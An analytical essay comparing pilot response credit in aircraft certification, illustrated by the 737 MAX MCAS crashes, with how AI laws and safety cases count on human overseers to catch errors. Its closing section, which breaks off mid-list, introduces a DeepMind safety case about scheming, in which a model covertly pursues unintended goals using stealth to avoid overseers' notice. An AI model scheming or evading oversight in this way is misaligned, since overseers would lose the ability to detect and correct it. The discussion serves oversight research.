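# Counting on human oversight of AI: a comparison with pilot response credit in aircraft certification

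## How aircraft certification counts on pilots, and what the 737 MAX showed

In aircraft certification, a government regulator checks that a new aircraft design is safe before airlines may fly it. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer must show, among other things, what will happen when equipment fails. Many failures on an airliner do no harm because a pilot notices and corrects them, and the manufacturer may count on this in its safety assessment. This allowance is called pilot response credit.

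Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) often make the same kind of allowance. A bank might let software recommend which loans to refuse and expect an employee to catch the bad recommendations. That employee is an overseer, a person whose job is to watch an AI system or check its outputs, with some power to correct or stop it. If the software's decisions take effect only after the employee has reviewed or approved them, there is a human in the loop. Some laws require human oversight, and some developers count on it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Oversight credit is a reduction in an AI system's assessed risk or legal duties based on the expectation that a person will catch its errors. The term is adapted from aviation and is not used in AI rules.

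An overseer who is present can still miss things, and automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is one of several reasons. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades and have written down when a manufacturer may count on a pilot. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case in which pilots did not respond as the manufacturer had assumed. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

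### Ranking failures by severity

A safety assessment begins with a list of failure conditions, which are the ways a system can go wrong and the effects of each. Different broken parts may lead to the same failure condition. Engineers rank each condition by severity, which determines how rare it must be. The current US guidance is the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024). It describes one acceptable way to comply with the underlying regulation, and a manufacturer may propose another.

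| Severity | Typical effects | Highest allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
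| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the failure condition to occur over the working life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For a fleet that flies 100 million hours in total, the limit is about 1,000 occurrences for a major failure condition and 0.1 for a catastrophic one. The catastrophic limit means roughly a one in ten chance that the condition ever occurs in that fleet.

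British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from their work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion hours. The FAA treats such figures as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

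The severity rank of a failure condition also determines how much evidence the manufacturer must provide. For a major condition, the manufacturer can often cite a similar system with a good service record, but a hazardous or catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed safety analysis. Moving a condition from catastrophic to major lets it happen ten thousand times as often, allows a single failure to cause it, and reduces the evidence required.

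### How an expected response earns credit

Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft's nose down. If nobody acts, the aircraft crashes, so the failure condition is catastrophic. But if the pilots notice within seconds and bring the nose back up, the only effect is some extra work, and the failure condition may be only major. The FAA lists the crew's ability to recognise a failure and reduce its effects among the alleviating factors that engineers may consider when they rank a failure condition. Any credit for the pilots' response therefore enters at the start of the assessment. An engineer who later calculates whether the equipment is reliable enough uses the "major" ranking and need not consider the pilots again.

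Paragraph 5.3.5 of the circular sets three checks for a manufacturer whose analysis depends on the crew:

- The aircraft actually provides the indication the crew is to rely on. Its sensors and logic must detect the situation across different causes, phases of flight and operating conditions.
- The crew will in fact recognise the indication.
- There is a reasonable expectation that the crew will complete the necessary action successfully and in time.

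The manufacturer carries out these checks by consulting engineers, pilots and human factors specialists (experts in how people perform with equipment) and looking at service experience. It must also consider what happens if the crew performs the action badly or not at all. Expert review can be enough in simpler situations, but in complex ones the specialists' conclusions "may need to be confirmed" in a simulator or in flight.

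Paragraph 8.2 adds conditions for the credit. The assessment must account for the information the crew receives, the complexity of the action and the pilots' response time. The credit must be consistent with service experience and with acceptable human factors evaluations. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or endanger other safety tasks, and the flight manual should describe it. In paragraph 6.3.3.2, the FAA warns that crew action should not replace proper design. It also asks the manufacturer to examine what happens if the crew does nothing or responds late. If the result would be severe, the manufacturer must pay special attention to the warnings and to how it evaluates the crew's response, but the failure condition does not automatically return to the higher rank.

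The FAA's position is that estimates of the probability of crew error are "not currently considered feasible", so the assessment does not include one. Instead, if experts judge that the indications are recognisable and the actions do not overload the crew, the analysis may treat the corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished, which means assuming that it happens every time.

Suppose a failure condition occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for "major", and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew fails to correct it. Crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 occurrences if crashes were to stay at one in a billion flight hours. No simulator trial with a handful of pilots could demonstrate so low a failure rate, and the circular doesn't require anyone to demonstrate it.

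The FAA issued this version of the circular in August 2024. The version in force when Boeing certified the 737 MAX dated from 1988, and it also let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately. After the accidents, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in the new version.

### The MCAS assumptions

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor. During development, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's remedy included a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor then showed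 an angle of attack above a set threshold, MCAS brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. A false high reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

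Two investigations reconstructed how Boeing had assessed that danger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), report ASR-19-01. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report and it is accusatory in places, but its account of the testing rests on internal Boeing emails and documents.

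Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not, up to the full movement it could command. For the normal range of flight it rated this failure condition "major". According to the NTSB, Boeing relied on four assumptions about pilots in its simulator assessment:

1. Pilots readily recognise a movement they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, without a special procedure.
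2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming the aircraft or by changing its configuration or flight conditions.
4. Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. They were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and the third closely follows the wording of an FAA flight test guide. Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the trim motor keeps running. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes turning off electric trim with two cutout switches.

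The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that MCAS was not required to have a second sensor because Boeing had not rated the failure as severe enough to require redundant features. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change.

### Three flights

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018 with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. As the nose came up, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, activated. Airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew briefly extended the flaps again, and once they were retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more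 than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these movements with the trim switches, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They too countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. They flew on with manual trim and landed.

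On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. By then the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died. The crew had identified the procedure Boeing expected, but that was not enough to save the aircraft.

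The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and that none of their responses matched what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Automation bias explains little here, since all three crews resisted the automatic movements from the start. They struggled to work out which of several alarms mattered most and which procedure applied to it.

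### What Boeing tested, and how

Boeing partly tested its assumptions about pilots, although critics sometimes describe them as untested. It put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to evaluate the response to an MCAS malfunction regardless of the cause. The test therefore left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor also produces. It showed that pilots could recognise one cue on its own, but in service that cue arrived among several others.

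An earlier simulator session had given a clearer warning. In an email of November 1, 2012, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing engineer described how two pilots had handled a runaway stabiliser in a demanding turn. One reacted in about four seconds, helped by what the engineer called teamwork. The other took more than ten seconds and found the condition catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing could count on training and knowledge of MCAS to make pilots respond quickly enough, and so design for a "hazardous" failure, or should assume that some pilots would be too slow and treat the failure as catastrophic.

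Boeing's later internal documents kept the "hazardous" rating for that manoeuvre, on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. Six of these documents, from 2015 to 2018, recorded the slow reaction and its catastrophic result. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and the program's chief engineer said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview in 2020.

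Two pilots are too few to show how often crews will respond slowly. Boeing's documents also place the turn in a different part of the flight envelope from the part Boeing rated "major", so the session did not directly contradict that rating. But one slow test pilot was reason enough to repeat the session with more pilots, including line pilots.

FAA guidance also presumed that a pilot would take four seconds to recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found no studies to substantiate the FAA's guidance on recognition and reaction times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reports.

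Other parts of the case were untested. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and decided that it would be no worse than a single activation. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter. Boeing had also identified false sensor data as a possible failure but, on engineering judgement, had not analysed it. When one engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen if a sensor was faulty, another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it kept running on the accident flights.

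The design also changed after much of this work. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The NTSB notes that pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator and Boeing kept the hazard rating, but did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures. That same month the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The engineer in 2012 had asked about a quick response from pilots who knew the system, but most pilots who flew the aircraft had never heard of it.

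After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed this history and concluded that nothing in it had broken the regulations. The committee took that as evidence that the regulations were flawed. That inference is fair, because a manufacturer could meet the rules of the time without ever exposing a pilot to the failure it was counting on the pilot to correct.

### After the first crash

In an emergency directive on November 7, 2018, the FAA told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and listed nine signs of a faulty sensor, but did not mention MCAS. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, arguing in answers to the committee that the signs differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser and that the directive left pilots without a correct picture of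 what the aircraft was doing.

At a meeting with American Airlines pilots later that month, a Boeing official rejected the claim that a single fault could make MCAS fail, saying that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system".

In December 2018 the FAA prepared a numerical assessment of the risk of another accident. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said at a hearing a year later that it assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA thus used a probability of crew error, although for certification it held that estimating one was not feasible. The little evidence from service was much less favourable. Of the two crews known to have met the failure by then, one had landed and the other had crashed, though neither had the directive to help them. Even the FAA's assumption would not have justified the original rating. If one crew in 100 fails to correct a fault that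 occurs at the limit for "major", the result is one crash in 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once per episode of high angle of attack. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can push the nose down, so that a pilot can always hold the nose up with the control column alone. The FAA also required simulator training and revised procedures, but the software changes reduce the reliance on pilots most, because they make the failure rarer and give pilots more time and control to deal with it.

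### Judging an assumed response time today

In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots' recognition and response. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory either.

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), researchers at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, looked for published data that FAA staff could use to judge a manufacturer's assumed response times and error rates. They report in *Human Factors Information and Processes* that the published data are insufficient. Manufacturers sometimes measure response times while developing new systems, but they treat the results as proprietary and rarely publish them.

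Published pilot response times vary widely with the task. Simulator studies from the early 1980s, on one aircraft, suggest that pilots take two to three seconds to detect an alert that demands immediate action, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to begin doing it. The total, eight to eleven seconds, is at least double the four seconds that FAA guidance assumed for a runaway stabiliser. In one early study of collision warnings, pilots responded in one to seven seconds. In another, where an advisory came 40 seconds before the command to climb or descend, they took less than two seconds on average. Pilots were slower in a French simulator study in which an automated function levelled the aircraft while they were trying to descend. Only seven of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening, taking 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added cues that pointed to the conflict,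 every pilot responded correctly.

Cardosi and colleagues caution against applying any of these numbers to a new aircraft. Performance depends on the task, the setting and the particular pilots, and pilots respond more slowly and make more errors when events are unusual. They regard a simulator result as a best case, because fatigue, workload and many other factors can worsen performance in service. They also oppose assigning error probabilities to crews the way engineers assign failure rates to components, because there is no standard pilot whose results would apply to all the others. They propose a shared repository of pilot performance data, drawn partly from anonymised airline safety records, but acknowledge that the cost might be prohibitive and that existing agreements with the airlines restrict use of the records.

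## Finding where an AI rule counts on a person

Engineers certifying an aircraft count on the pilots at an identifiable step, when they rank a failure condition. Laws on AI rarely label the equivalent step. One way to find it is to imagine the same system with no overseer and ask which legal duties would change. If new duties would apply, the rule gives credit for oversight. If the duties would stay the same but the organisation would be breaking one of them, oversight is a required safeguard, though the organisation may still give it credit in its own risk assessment. A few rules also require a second person to check.

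Six entries from European Union (EU) and US law show the range. In the EU's AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Provision | Assumption about the person | Proof required | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Plays a real part in the decision | No set form | The organisation responsible for the decision |
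| AI Act Article 6(3) | Does the substantive work, or properly reviews what the system flags | A written self-assessment | Provider |
| US clinical software exemption | Has the time and information to check a recommendation | Explanations in the software or labelling, sometimes a usability test | Developer |
| AI Act Articles 9 and 14 | Can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Technical documentation, with no required success rate | Provider |
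| AI Act Article 26 | Has competence, training, authority and support | No set form | Deployer |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Will, with a second person, stop false matches | Two separate confirmations of each match | Provider plans the check, deployer carries it out |

### Rules that a person can switch off

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" is what gives credit for a person's involvement. A bank whose software refuses loans by itself falls under Article 22, but the article does not apply if an employee genuinely decides each application and uses the software only for advice. The rest of the GDPR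 still applies in that case.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the GDPR does not make clear how involved the employee must be, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the credit given for a human decision in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA supplied the score and a lender decided on the loan, so formally a human made the decision. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a final decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on the automated score, even when the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

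A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs evidence of how its employees use the score. It could start by counting how often they depart from the score, but a low count could mean either that the score is good or that nobody is checking it.

The AI Act has a similar exit. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists uses that normally put a system in that class, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

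- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

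Only the third condition mentions human review, but the second and fourth also depend on a person doing the substantive work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. A provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. A system that produces a specific recommendation about a case does more than a preparatory task. Under Article 6(3) itself, a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Software that scores job applicants on such qualities is therefore high-risk even if recruiters check its scores.

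The third condition is less strict. Suppose software compares a teacher's grades with the same teacher's past grading and flags a grade that looks too low. Under the draft guidelines, "proper" review means that the teacher looks again at everything that went into the original grade, along with the software's information. A teacher who just raises every flagged grade has let the software do the grading, so the exemption no longer fits.

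Few people outside the company would find out. The provider assesses its own system before putting it on the market. Article 6(4), on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, requires the provider to document that assessment, register the system and give the documentation to national authorities on request. In July 2026 an EU amending law, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, deleted two items from the registration entry, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt.

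Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the exemption sets no standard for the role of the person who makes the decision and provides no way to verify that the person was not simply following the system. The Act's provisions on automation bias don't apply, because they cover only high-risk systems and an exempted system is not classed as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines came later and partly answer this criticism by defining proper review, but they don't explain how a provider would show that reviewers do it. The Commission also states that the guidelines are not binding.

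In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a "device". In 2016, Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude some software that advises clinicians. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on this exclusion. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

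For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data. This information helps a clinician who wants to check, but the FDA asks for little evidence that clinicians do check, noting only that "in some cases" developers may need to perform usability testing. The exclusion is part of the legal definition of a device, so a developer that believes its software qualifies does not need the agency's approval first.

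The guidance is stricter about time. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary medical data can fall outside the FDA's requirements, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 version removed most of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion, so time pressure now matters mainly under the fourth.

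The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is convenient for developers and probably for clinicians, but it leaves the clinician no listed alternative to compare with the recommendation. The policy therefore relies more on the clinician's independent review, which the developer may never have tested.

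### Oversight as one safeguard among several

A provider whose system is high-risk has no such exemption. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify the system's risks, take measures against them and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Other articles cover data, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14(1) also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

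The fourth paragraph, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

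The first three abilities help an overseer notice an error, and the last two let the overseer act on it. An overseer could have all five and still miss most errors. Article 14 does not require the provider to report the share of errors that overseers notice (the detection rate) or to show that overseers act in time. The provider must enable the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the case.

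As proof, the provider supplies technical documentation showing that the system complies. Article 9 also requires tests of the AI system against measures and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. The provider could include overseers in these tests, but the article does not expressly require it.

Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but remains free to organise its own staff and resources. The deployer might therefore assign someone who has the right qualifications but only two minutes per case, when the provider may have assumed a rested specialist with ten.

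Article 26 does not specify what evidence a deployer must keep about its overseers. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether that person is competent or has time to do it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, gives the new dates:

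- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or help to keep safe, a regulated product such as a medical device.

A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. For AI in aircraft, the EU must instead take Article 14 and the related requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

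The Omnibus left Articles 9, 14 and 26 themselves unchanged but rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. All providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Compliance with Article 4 therefore does not prove that overseers are competent.

Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and then officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, name two relevant documents then in development, the Trustworthiness Framework of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105, which was at the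 committee draft stage. The Omnibus tells the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", and the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 leave guidance on the high-risk requirements to later documents. Anyone who cites one of these standards in support of oversight credit should check whether it is final and whether it requires a test of overseers or only a description of them.

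### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule relies on two people to stop a false match that one might let through.

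The provision doesn't require anyone to measure how often a pair confirms a false match. The word "separately" implies that the second person should do more than endorse the first one's answer. But both may be looking at the same blurred image next to the same suggested name, and can then easily make the same mistake. The value of the second check depends on how often they do.

The requirement also has a large exception, since it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas have the most power to act against someone based on a match. A safety case that counts on two reviewers should therefore show that there will be a second reviewer.

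### Does Article 14 itself grant credit?

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology and public policy, made the best-known case against laws of this type in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are largely unable to do what the policies require, since studies find that they often follow an algorithm's bad advice without recognising that it is bad. Second, and as a result, relying on such oversight legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms. A government agency can point to the person in charge and avoid harder questions about whether to use the algorithm at all, and it can easily blame that person when something goes wrong.

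Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. Green does not propose better-trained overseers as the main remedy.

A defender of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, without relieving them of any other duty. The European Commission's draft guidelines support this reading. Under them, human involvement does not affect whether a system's intended use falls under Annex III, and oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet. There is also evidence that design makes a difference. In the French simulator study, for example, better cues led every pilot to respond correctly.

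The reply holds for the legal classification but is weaker for the risk assessment. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". A provider will therefore tend to count on overseers to deal with whatever the other measures have not fixed. Suppose software wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants. If overseers catch nine in ten of these errors, 20 people are still wrongly rejected, compared with 100 if they catch half. The provider has to judge under Article 9 whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may base that judgement on the nine-in-ten rate without anyone having measured it, which amounts to oversight credit even if it is not called that.

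Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider has to assess whether its measures against automation bias work. On their reading, the Act already requires some of the evidence that Green finds missing. The opposing reading relies on Article 14(4), under which the provider need only "enable" the overseer, and a good manual and a stop button might be enough. The first reading fits the purpose of the article better, since oversight that nobody has shown to work can hardly be called effective. No court can have ruled on the question yet, because the duties do not apply until December 2027. Whichever reading is correct, Green's objection still applies to the provisions in the GDPR, Article 6(3) and US medical software law that remove duties when a person is present.

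### Who answers for automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They quote a European Parliament opinion warning that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases. The opinion refers to experiments showing that people can end up giving AI more autonomy than its designers intended. The final Act contains no such warning and requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias.

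Article 14 of the Act sets a modest goal, awareness of automation bias, and places the duty on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how far people over-rely on a system. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles, read together, oblige deployers to act on the causes they control. That interpretation is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as no more than telling overseers that the bias exists.

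Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased, because people also make mistakes for other reasons. An investigator would need to examine many decisions, or re-create the oversight process in a slow and expensive experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could check what overseers were told about automation bias, or look at time stamps for signs that they approved cases too quickly to have read them. This evidence is much easier to get if the deployer has kept records from the start.

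Sometimes it isn't clear what the correct decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from earlier work by Langer and colleagues. A provider declares that its recruitment software is fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. An overseer might still judge it fair, perhaps because selecting one more woman would close the gap, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's formula. Whether the overseer missed an error depends on whose definition of fairness applies. Anyone who claims that people will catch unfair outputs therefore has to specify which outputs count as unfair.

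Article 14 of the Act also mentions only over-reliance on AI, though people sometimes distrust algorithms that are more accurate than they are. An overseer who rejected every output would catch every error but would also reject every correct output. Providers may still find it safer to design systems that encourage overseers to reject too much, as Laux and Ruschemeier warn, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences.

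### Checklists or tests

Langer and colleagues give sample items for a checklist that an authority could use to verify compliance: the overseer has been told about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. Auditors know how to work from checklists, and doing so costs little, but an oversight arrangement could meet all three items and still catch almost no errors.

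The alternative is to test how well people oversee the system. In the studies that Langer and colleagues describe, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's output, to see which helps overseers more.

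Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are demanding. People trained in psychology or human-computer interaction need to plan them and interpret the results. Results may not carry over from one setting to another, for example from hospital staff to loan officers. It is unclear how often to repeat a test, for instance after a software update or a change of personnel, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. A small company may not be able to afford them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing could be the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to prescribe it for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternatives are a standard that refers to the current state of research, or a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

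Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards as the best possible. They suggest combining the methods, using a checklist first and then a test if the checklist gives no clear answer.

That trigger would miss some dangerous cases. The 737 MAX would probably have done well on a checklist, because Boeing could have ticked off a written procedure, trained crews and cutout switches. Even a clear pass can be wrong, so it makes more sense to base the need for a test on how much harm would follow if the overseer failed. The aviation circular AC 25.1309-1B likewise calls for more evidence when a failure would be more severe.

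Scaling the effort like this also answers part of the cost objection. A company does not need a laboratory study of its clerks to use AI for sorting incoming mail. But if it calls its recruitment software acceptably safe because recruiters will catch the errors, it is relying on how often they catch them, and measuring that is part of the expense of making the claim. If the company can't afford the test, it can assess the risk as if nobody were checking. Article 14 would still require it to make oversight possible.

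## Finding where an AI safety case counts on a person

A safety case can depend on human overseers without having a section on oversight. The author may have relied on an assumption about them much earlier, for instance when deciding how capable a system must be before it is dangerous. This makes the dependence harder to find than in a law, which gives credit for oversight in a specific article or criterion.

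Every safety case has a top claim, such as "this system will not cause severe harm in this use". The author supports it with narrower claims, and those with evidence or further claims. A reader can find the premises about people by starting at the top and asking what would have to be true for each claim to hold. The case counts on a person wherever the answer involves somebody noticing, checking, approving, reporting or stopping something. Phrases like "would be caught" are an obvious sign of this. A threshold of skill, speed or secrecy is a less obvious sign, because the author may have set it assuming that people would be watching.

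The next step is to suppose that the marked premise is false and trace the effect up to the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on several claims together, losing one breaks the argument, but if any one of them would be enough alone, the others can still support the conclusion. This takes only some reading time and shows which premises about people are worth testing.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

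In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It contains a safety case for using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A system with such goals is misaligned. DeepMind's top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Barrett and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in two steps:

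1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (the ability to act without overseers noticing) and at least basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge).
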